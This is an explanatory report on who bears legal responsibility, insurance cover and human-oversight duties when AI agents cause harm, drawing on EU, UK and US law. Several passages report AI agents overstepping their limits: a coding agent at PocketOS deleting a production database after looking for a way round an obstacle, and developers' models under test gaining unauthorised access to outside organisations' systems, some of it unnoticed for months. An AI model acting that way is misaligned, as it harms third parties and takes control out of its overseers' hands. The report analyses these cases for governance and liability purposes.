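Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents within a week in early March 2026. During one, on 5 March, customers could not check out, open their account details or see prices for about six hours.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that the Financial Times had seen in two versions. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed that line before managers met to discuss the outages. The deletion could mean that Amazon hid an embarrassing cause or that it corrected a claim the evidence did not support.

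Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the error spread further than it should have.

Other internal documents, obtained by Business Insider and described by NDTV, give the number of orders Amazon lost in two of the outages. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. The documents attribute this partly to Amazon's AI tool Q. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone released a change without the formal documentation and approval process.

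If these figures are right, the later outage accounted for about 98% of the orders lost in the two outages. The documents attribute it to a skipped process, without mentioning AI. Amazon accepts that an AI tool played a part in one outage, probably the earlier one, although its statement does not give a date.

By Amazon's account, the AI tool in this case could not act on its own and only gave advice, which a person followed. A company could keep a person in charge of every change and still have this kind of outage if that person trusts the advice without checking it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the March outages as a warning about deploying AI in production, but they are much weaker evidence about the risks of letting agents act alone.

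Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 of its most important retail systems. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two people to review their work before making changes. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, an Amazon spokesperson said that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for every AI-assisted change, although some reports presented the reset as a crackdown on AI-written code. The reset shows that Amazon wanted more human checks on critical changes, but not that it considered AI the main problem.

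### What "user error" and "AI error" explain

"User error" explains why the damage was possible. At AWS, somebody had given a role too many permissions. At PocketOS, a powerful credential was stored in a file where any program on that machine might find it. Both weaknesses can exist without an agent, and people make the same kinds of mistakes as agents. If TV4 is right about its series, a person deleted months of work and a failed backup made the loss worse, much as first seemed to have happened at PocketOS.

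"AI error" explains why the damage happened when it did. The credential at PocketOS was harmless until an agent looked for a way around an obstacle. An engineer with the same access would probably have asked a colleague about the mismatch before deleting a disk. Calling the event user error leaves out the agent's behavior as a cause, and a company that looks only at permissions may not notice that its agent tends to overreach.

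Amazon told the Financial Times that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. But Nolan cites a December 2025 CodeRabbit report that found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code changes as in human ones, across 470 changes to open-source projects. CodeRabbit sells code review, however, and models have improved since then. A flaw in proposed code is also different from an agent deleting a live system.

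An agent that makes mistakes no more often than a person may still do more damage because it does more work. Suppose an engineer makes 20 changes a day using a role that can delete a production system, and one change in 100,000 goes disastrously wrong. That is 5,000 changes over 250 working days, so the company can expect one disaster every 20 years. If an agent makes 400 changes a day with the same role and the same error rate, the company can expect one a year. The agent would have to be 20 times as reliable as the engineer to keep the annual risk the same.

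A misconfigured role that was tolerable while only a few people used it may become a serious risk once agents use it. The misconfiguration is still a human error, but agents are likely to increase the damage it causes.

The people explaining these incidents also have something to gain. Amazon sells Kiro and would rather blame a role than its product. Railway benefits from attention to the agent and to the customer's credential. Crane had left that credential in a file, and so has reason to stress the failures of Cursor and Railway. The most reliable parts of these accounts are the admissions, such as Railway's that its deletion route had no delay.

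A company that uses agents can change its permissions and backups more easily than it can change a model, so it is often more practical to attribute damage to user error than to the model. This does not settle who is legally responsible.

### When an agent reaches another organisation

An agent can also harm companies that have nothing to do with it. In July and August 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. TechTarget lists OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, and one from Meta on 5 August. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests.

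The first known victim in OpenAI's case was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) later reported that the case had also affected another technology company, Modal Labs. OpenAI counted four affected accounts on four services in total and planned to notify the owners directly.

These were tests of hacking ability, which differ from ordinary business use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, in the incidents Anthropic disclosed, the developer had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the evaluation. The disclosures therefore give little idea of how often a normally configured office agent would do something similar, but they make it harder to assume that an agent's mistakes will stay inside the company running it.

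Third parties have little control over this risk. They do not choose the agent's permissions or see its approval prompts and logs, and they may not even know that anything has happened. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations affected in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed. TechTarget reports that one incident went undetected for months.

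A company that uses no agents still needs to detect unusual access to its systems, whether by a person or an agent. It also depends on whoever runs the agent to find and report the problem. The developers in these cases did so publicly, but a small company might never notice that its agent had strayed into a supplier's systems, and then nobody would warn the supplier.

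## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does, and who pays?

A company that deploys an agent usually has to answer to customers and regulators for what the agent does, even if another company built it. Blaming the agent has so far failed as a defence. The law is less settled when an agent gets into another organisation's systems or makes a contract its deployer never wanted. The deployer may also struggle to recover its losses, because suppliers cap their liability and some insurers now exclude losses caused by AI.

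### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known early ruling concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that took actions. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay.

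Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

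Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

The ruling does not bind other courts or make a company liable for every mistake its software makes. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline with good evidence that it tested and monitored its chatbot might have had a better defence, but that defence would have rested on the airline's own conduct rather than on blaming the chatbot.

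### Why responsibility returns to the deployer

An AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so an injured customer would have no one to claim from if the agent alone were responsible. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The firm thinks courts are unlikely to treat an agent as an independent legal actor, and expects them to ask whether whoever deployed it authorised its conduct.

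According to PYMNTS, California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from blaming an AI system for harm, whether they built, altered or only used it. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, but the agent's autonomy is not a defence in itself.

In the UK, the CMA says a company is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even when a third party designed or supplied the agent. A retailer therefore cannot send customers to the supplier when a bought-in agent refuses refunds they are legally owed. The CMA also warns that a company may break the law if it does not check whether its supplier has trained the agent properly. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding, but the consumer law it explains is.

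### What regulators have said and done

Regulators in the UK and the United States have issued warnings, opened enquiries and, in one reported case, started a formal investigation. None of these steps is a penalty for something an agent did.

*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. The four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published it on 30 October 2026. They are the CMA, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom. According to the DRCF (2026), the regulators' letter to ministers of 16 November sets out what they expect of firms bringing such agents to market.

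These documents matter most to companies that sell agents to the public. A retailer using an agent to answer its own customers will probably find the CMA's earlier guidance more directly useful.

MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that in April the forum said that autonomous systems blur liability, consent and user control. Firms had asked for outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy. Even when a regulator is sure that somebody is responsible, it may struggle to prove who authorised a particular action.

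Several weeks of discussions with the CMA led Meta to change the terms and conditions of its personal agent, Muse, to make them fairer to consumers before its UK launch on 24 November. The CMA (2026) says such terms should not contain surprises about "where responsibility lies if something goes wrong". It is still in discussions with Meta and has not announced a finding that Meta broke the law.

In financial services, individual managers can also be responsible. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that when a firm uses agents, its regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. A bank's senior manager may therefore have a personal reason to know what the bank's agents can do.

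The ICO is still gathering information. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent agent tests and deployments. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO announced these enquiries on 8 October, along with changes that ten developers had made or promised in how they handle personal data. Those changes followed two years of scrutiny of the developers' models and were not a response to the agent enquiries.

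On the same day, the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence. Its themes include agent security, logging and who counts as the controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and has the main duties under data protection law. The responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

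A retailer that decides to use customers' order histories to assess refunds is almost certainly a controller. Its supplier may only be processing the data on the retailer's behalf, but the supplier could become a controller too if it uses the same records to improve its own product. These roles are harder to separate when an agent calls several outside services.

The ICO has said more firmly that AI agency does not remove "human, and therefore organisational, responsibility", according to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. The ICO reasons that organisations can control which actions an agent may take and what information it can reach. A company that gives an agent unnecessary access to customer records would struggle to argue that any resulting leak was outside its control.

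Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar argument on 25 September, comparing agents to tools (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). When someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson thinks companies describe agents as if they were people partly to avoid liability.

The comparison fits an agent that follows instructions better than one that goes beyond them. For example, nobody at PocketOS told its coding agent to delete a database. But the FTC generally does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead or harm consumers, so it may be able to act against the company even if the agent did something unexpected.

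Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan believes this remark creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies need logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the company enforced. That goes further than the remark, since a chair's comment at a conference is not a rule. But without such logs, a company would have trouble showing that it acted carefully.

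Reports at the end of September said the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation focuses on safety controls, consumer data and agents that operated outside their test environments. Opening an investigation is not a finding that any of the three broke the law.

### When an agent enters another company's systems

Consumer law can hold a company responsible without proof of intent, but computer-crime laws usually require it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to holding people liable for what agents do.

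Suppose a company asks an agent to check a supplier's delivery dates. The agent cannot open the page, so it uses an old credential it finds in a shared folder to enter the supplier's internal system. No employee intended this, and the law does not recognise an agent as having intentions. The basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 poses a similar problem, because it requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised.

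The supplier could still sue for negligence or breach of contract, which do not normally require intent. Prosecutors might also have a stronger case if the company's logs had recorded earlier break-ins and a manager knew about them but left the agent running.

The developers' incidents in the summer of 2026 could test these rules. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 1 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems. The number notified is an upper estimate of how many organisations' systems the agents entered. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions a Hugging Face lawsuit, which could help show what a developer owes to an organisation that never chose to use its agent.

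Intent is less of an obstacle when an agent's whole purpose is to enter another company's service. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a shopping agent that logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request and bought products for them. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction against the agent. According to PYMNTS, the court considered the users' permission insufficient because Amazon had not authorised the access.

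As of June 2026, the case was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The ruling could still change, because a preliminary injunction is a temporary order based on how strong a case looks before trial. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that if the ruling stands, platforms could block outside agents even when users want them. That could limit consumer choice and protect the platforms' advertising revenue.

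The same reasoning could affect ordinary business agents. An employee may have a valid login for a supplier's ordering site whose terms forbid automated access. If the ruling stands and other courts follow it, a company that gives that login to an agent may need the supplier's permission as well as the employee's.

### Contracts that nobody meant to make

An agent with access to an ordering system can also commit its deployer to a purchase. If a manager asks for 100 boxes of printer paper and the agent orders 10,000, the seller may have no reason to suspect a mistake. Companies have used automatic ordering for decades, and courts generally do not let them out of a contract just because no person reviewed it. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract with no person involved.

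In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on a dispute over automated trades. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange caused automated orders to spend customers' Bitcoin on Ether, another cryptocurrency. B2C2, a trading company, sold its Ether to these customers for about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day and argued that they had been a mistake.

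Most of the judges disagreed and held Quoine liable for breach of contract. Nobody was thinking about the trades when they happened, so the judges considered what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the company's software. The programmer did not know that the other side would be trading by mistake, so the contracts stood.

It is less clear how this would work with an AI agent. B2C2's program followed fixed rules, so a court could examine what its programmer expected those rules to do, but a language model determines its actions as it runs. A court might look instead at the knowledge of the employee who gave the instruction, the manager who set the agent's limits or the company that built the model, and each could lead to a different result.

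The United Nations' *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, unless the parties agree otherwise. It has no force until a country adopts it. An optional provision protects that person from an action they could not reasonably have expected, but only if the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

Under that provision, the buyer of the printer paper would probably have to honour the order if its business sometimes needed such quantities. A seller who had supplied 100 boxes every month for years would have a weaker claim. A company could strengthen its case by telling suppliers in writing that a named manager must confirm any order above a set value.

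### Dividing the loss among several companies

A deployer that has compensated its customers may want to recover the money from others who contributed to the loss. In the PocketOS case, PocketOS had left a powerful credential in a file, Cursor supplied the coding tool, Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately. Each company could argue that the damage would not have happened without another company's mistake.

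A negligence claim would depend on what each company should reasonably have done. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct that seems reasonable now could look negligent once the industry has agreed on better practice. If most hosting companies start to delay deletions by 48 hours, as Railway now does, a company that still deletes data immediately may find that choice harder to defend.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the most important American case on suppliers' liability so far, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against people on grounds including race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was an "agent" of the employers using its software, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf.

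In May 2025, the court let the age-discrimination claims proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people over 40 could join, but it had not decided whether any discrimination took place. If the plaintiffs win, a supplier could be directly liable for decisions its customers delegated to its software. Injured people would then have another company to sue, and the employers could still be liable.

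Florida's attorney general is using a different theory against OpenAI, according to PYMNTS. It treats an AI system as a product that can be defectively designed or sold without enough warning. Someone harmed by an agent may want to bring this kind of claim because the developer is often richer than the deployer. The claim is harder to prove when the deployer chose the agent's tools, permissions and instructions.

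European law will make some product claims easier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence.

However, only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. A business in PocketOS's position could not use it to claim for a deleted booking database and would need to rely on its contracts or prove that a supplier was at fault.

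### The possible EU cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic under the EU AI Act. The cases concern agents that escaped test environments and accessed outside organisations during the summer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Faisal says the decision could slip into January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened either case.

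The Commission's AI Office had already asked both companies for information about their security, outside evaluation of their models and monitoring of how people use the models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described those requests in October as the first enforcement test of the Act's limits. The Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had published voluntarily did not contain enough information.

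*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Commission officials argue that the exemption ends once a developer's agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU.

The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but a developer could argue that it never intended to test its model on the live internet. Faisal reports that Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and the exemption looks weaker for any model already on sale at the time of the test.

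The possible cases concern the duties of developers that offer general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and not the duties of companies that use those models. A retailer that connects one to its refund system does not have to evaluate the model for large-scale risks or report on it to the AI Office. The retailer could take on some of a developer's duties if it retrained the model very extensively, but not through ordinary instructions and settings.

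A deployer could still be affected, because the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that has built its refund process around that model would then need a replacement quickly. The AI Act also has separate rules for deployers, including human oversight duties for some uses.

### What supplier contracts cover

A supplier's contract often limits a deployer's claim more than the law does. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms generally capped liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. They also excluded most indirect losses, such as lost profits. Both companies promised to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims, but that promise doesn't cover other harm, such as an agent deleting a company's records.

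If the retailer pays £2,000 a month for its model, a cap of 12 months' fees limits its claim to £24,000. If its agent wrongly refuses refunds to thousands of customers and the retailer spends £400,000 on compensation and repairs, it can recover at most 6% of that, even if it proves that the developer broke the contract. It may well recover nothing, because developers usually warn that their models make mistakes and leave the companies using them to check the results.

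The cap also shrinks relative to the possible loss as models get cheaper, because the cap is based on the deployer's bill while the loss depends on what the agent can access. A deployer can pay very little for tokens and still give an agent access to a payment system worth millions.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher liability cap for data breaches or security failures. In the UK, a court may refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, but this is not a reliable protection for business customers. A company that uses one supplier for the model, another for the agent and a third for its tools may face three separate caps and have no supplier that accepts responsibility for the whole system.

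These contracts only divide the loss between the companies that sign them. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that they "do not bind consumers or regulators". The retailer must still pay any fine and whatever it owes its customers while it argues with its suppliers.

### What insurance covers

Many older business insurance policies do not mention AI, so whether they cover an agent's mistake depends on wording insurers wrote for other risks. A cyber policy may pay for a theft like the one from Drift's customers, because someone broke in with stolen credentials. It may not pay when a company's own agent deletes a database using valid permissions, unless it also covers accidental system failures.

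Fraud cover has a similar problem. Some policies pay when a criminal tricks an employee into transferring money. If hidden instructions in a complaint cause an AI refund agent to transfer money, the insurer could argue that the agent is not an employee. The CMA's comparison between agents and employees would not settle this, because it is about consumer law, not insurance contracts.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The broader version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A narrower version removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.

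These exclusions may make little difference to a company whose agent deletes data, since standard American general liability policies already don't count lost electronic data as property damage. They matter more if an agent publishes a false accusation about a customer or gives instructions that lead to an injury.

The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy. It applies to claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by any person or entity. A company whose policy includes this wording could lose cover even if the agent belonged to one of its suppliers. It might also face a dispute over a loss in which AI played only a small part, as in Amazon's retail outages.

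An insurance policy's limits can matter as much as its exclusions. In May 2025, the Financial Times described a technology policy that covered up to $5 million in losses but paid no more than $25,000 for AI-related claims. A company with that policy might believe its agent was covered up to the full limit, when the cap for AI-related claims was only 0.5% of that amount.

Other insurers are selling new cover. In 2025 Armilla, a startup, launched a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay legal costs and damages when an AI tool performs worse than expected. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A mistake alone does not trigger the policy, so a company could still have to pay for a single disastrous action by an agent that otherwise performed as expected.

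## Which rules require human oversight, and can a largely autonomous agent meet them?

Most laws that govern an agent's work apply in the same way when a person does the work. If a retailer unlawfully refuses a refund, it doesn't matter whether a clerk or an agent made the decision. A smaller group of rules requires human oversight. In Europe the most important are the EU AI Act, whose oversight duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies.

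A largely autonomous agent can probably comply with the AI Act. For high-risk systems, the Act requires people who can understand, monitor and stop the system, but it rarely requires them to approve each action. Article 22 of the GDPR is a bigger obstacle because it restricts software from making significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. A recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it probably isn't meaningfully involved.

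### Use, not autonomy, makes a system high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing definitions cover them. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. For most companies, these are systems used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, managing workers or scoring people's creditworthiness.

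According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change whether a use is on that list. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision, while the retailer's refund agent is not high-risk even if it issues refunds without human approval, because refunds are not listed. The Act lists credit scoring but exempts fraud detection, although fraud systems often block payments in milliseconds with nobody involved.

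A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the examples of scheduling interviews and organising CVs in a searchable database. Human involvement may help show that a task is preparatory, but adding an approval step is not enough on its own to qualify for the exemption. Systems that profile people, by using their data to evaluate them, can never qualify.

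Splitting the work between several agents doesn't help either. If one agent extracts skills from CVs, another scores them and a third writes the rejections, the draft treats all three as one system.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers (the Act's term for companies that develop systems and put them on the market) sell them for almost any office task. The European Commission would treat such an agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows the agent screening applicants.

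If the provider clearly excludes hiring and a company uses the agent for hiring anyway, the company may take on the provider's duties. These are much heavier than a deployer's and include designing the system so that people can oversee it. A change of purpose can be enough to cause this, even if the company doesn't retrain the model.

The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission consulted on them in draft form. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

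### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 concerns the design of a high-risk system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing the system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
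- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Article 14's list of oversight measures does not include approving each action. The Act requires prior confirmation for only one use, remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 therefore probably allows an agent to act first and a person to check later in other high-risk uses.

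Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. A company that lets a hiring agent act alone would therefore need better monitoring and a faster way to stop it than one whose agent only makes suggestions.

Stopping an agent safely is harder than stopping a program that only produces scores. If a recruiter halts an agent halfway through sending 1,800 rejections, the company needs to know which applicants have already received one and whether any helper agents are still running. The company can withdraw a rejection, but this does little for the applicant if someone else already has the job.

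Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on AI. But awareness doesn't guarantee better checking. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers who knew that the automatic checks were limited still left most of the hidden defects unfixed.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who can override the agent but has to justify every override to a manager may not have the necessary authority.

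The deployer must also monitor the system and retain any logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

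Companies may find it harder to prove that they meet these duties than to understand them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, describes deployers who assume that compliance is the vendor's job and lack evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system. The article draws on one adviser's experience with clients, so it does not show how common the problem is.

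### The new dates and the fines

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay mainly to unfinished technical standards.

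Systems already in use before the rules apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Companies often change an agent's model, tools and instructions, and it is unclear which of these changes would count as significant. If a company lets a ranking agent start rejecting people in 2028, it would probably be unwise to assume the agent is still exempt.

The Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, a weaker duty than the original requirement to ensure it.

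The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* allows companies to be fined for breaches of Article 26, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €40 million could be fined at most €1.2 million. Companies cannot yet be fined this way over a hiring agent, because the duties have not started.

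### When a decision is "solely automated"

Article 22 of the GDPR applies regardless of the AI Act's dates or risk classes. It generally gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, as Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* explains. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents.

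Even when one of these exceptions applies, the company must protect the person's rights. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person signs off on it. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 could therefore apply to a company whose agent only makes recommendations, if its staff almost always follow them.

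The largest known penalty in this area is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* cites breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to tell people how their data is used. Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without any human review, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026).

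Uber has appealed, so the fine could still change. The case concerns older software, not a language-model agent, and no comparable fine involving such an agent is known. It is still relevant to agents because Article 22 covers any kind of automated processing.

An earlier dispute over Uber's drivers is closer to the problem of habitual approval. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in some dismissals was more than symbolic. Their involvement was not enough without evidence of what they had reviewed.

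The Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a simplification of EU digital law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights group EDRi, reports that a compromise text in the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change. Companies should not plan on a looser rule unless legislators adopt one.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. A company can now make most significant decisions automatically on any ordinary legal basis for using personal data, without needing one of the three exceptions. It still has to tell people about the decision and let them challenge it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, are subject to tighter limits.

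The UK law defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so the quality of review still matters. But a British company whose review isn't meaningful mainly has to provide the safeguards, whereas a company under the EU rule may have no lawful way to automate the decision.

### A hiring agent that starts to reject people

Suppose the online retailer opens a warehouse in the Netherlands and receives 2,000 applications for 50 jobs. It first uses an agent to organise the CVs, then gradually gives the agent more to do.

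| What the agent does | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | GDPR Article 22, already in force |
|---|---|---|
| Organises CVs and books interviews | Usually exempt | Does not apply |
| Ranks applicants, and recruiters consider every application | High-risk | Probably does not apply |
| Ranks applicants, and recruiters read only the top 200 | High-risk | Probably applies to the other 1,800 |
| Proposes rejections for a recruiter to approve | High-risk | Depends on the quality of the review |
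| Rejects applicants unaided | High-risk | Applies |

The agent becomes high-risk under the AI Act once it starts ranking job applicants, even if it doesn't yet reject any. From then on, the retailer's basic duties under Article 26 include assigning competent overseers, monitoring the agent, keeping logs and notifying applicants. These duties and the risk class stay the same when the agent begins to act alone, but the oversight has to match its greater autonomy.

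Article 22 can apply earlier than the retailer expects. If recruiters read only the 200 highest-ranked applications, no person has considered the other 1,800, and the agent has in effect rejected them. Describing the agent as a tool that merely helps recruiters would be accurate only for the applications they read.

The retailer might respond by asking a recruiter to approve each of the 1,800 rejections. If the recruiter spends five seconds on each, hardly enough to read a name and a score, the work takes two and a half hours. Allowing two minutes each, so that the recruiter can at least compare the CV with the job's requirements, raises the total to 60 hours.

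A recruiter can approve nearly everything the agent proposes and still pass the test. For example, if the agent proposes to reject only people who lack a legally required forklift licence, a careful recruiter would agree almost every time. The retailer would need to show that the recruiter saw the relevant facts, had time to consider them and could reverse the decision. Records of decisions the recruiter changed would help, as would testing whether the recruiter catches plainly wrong rejections planted among the agent's proposals.

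It is less clear whether habitual approval would breach the AI Act. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so the retailer could appoint trained reviewers and keep logs, and the reviewers could still miss most errors. A regulator could reasonably argue that a reviewer with five seconds per case lacks the "necessary support", but no court has decided how much support is necessary.

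If the agent rejects applicants on its own, the retailer needs one of Article 22's exceptions. Consent is a weak basis, because applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. According to the European authorities' guidance, an employer with an exceptionally large number of applications may need automatic screening before it can make a contract with anyone. This retailer would probably struggle to make that argument, because it has only 60 hours of reading to do for 50 jobs.

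For a similar warehouse in Britain, the retailer could probably let the agent reject applicants if the retailer provided the UK safeguards and the agent did not rely on sensitive data. Equality law would still apply in both countries. If the agent had learned to reject applicants with career breaks more often, for example, it might disadvantage women whether or not a recruiter approved its choices.

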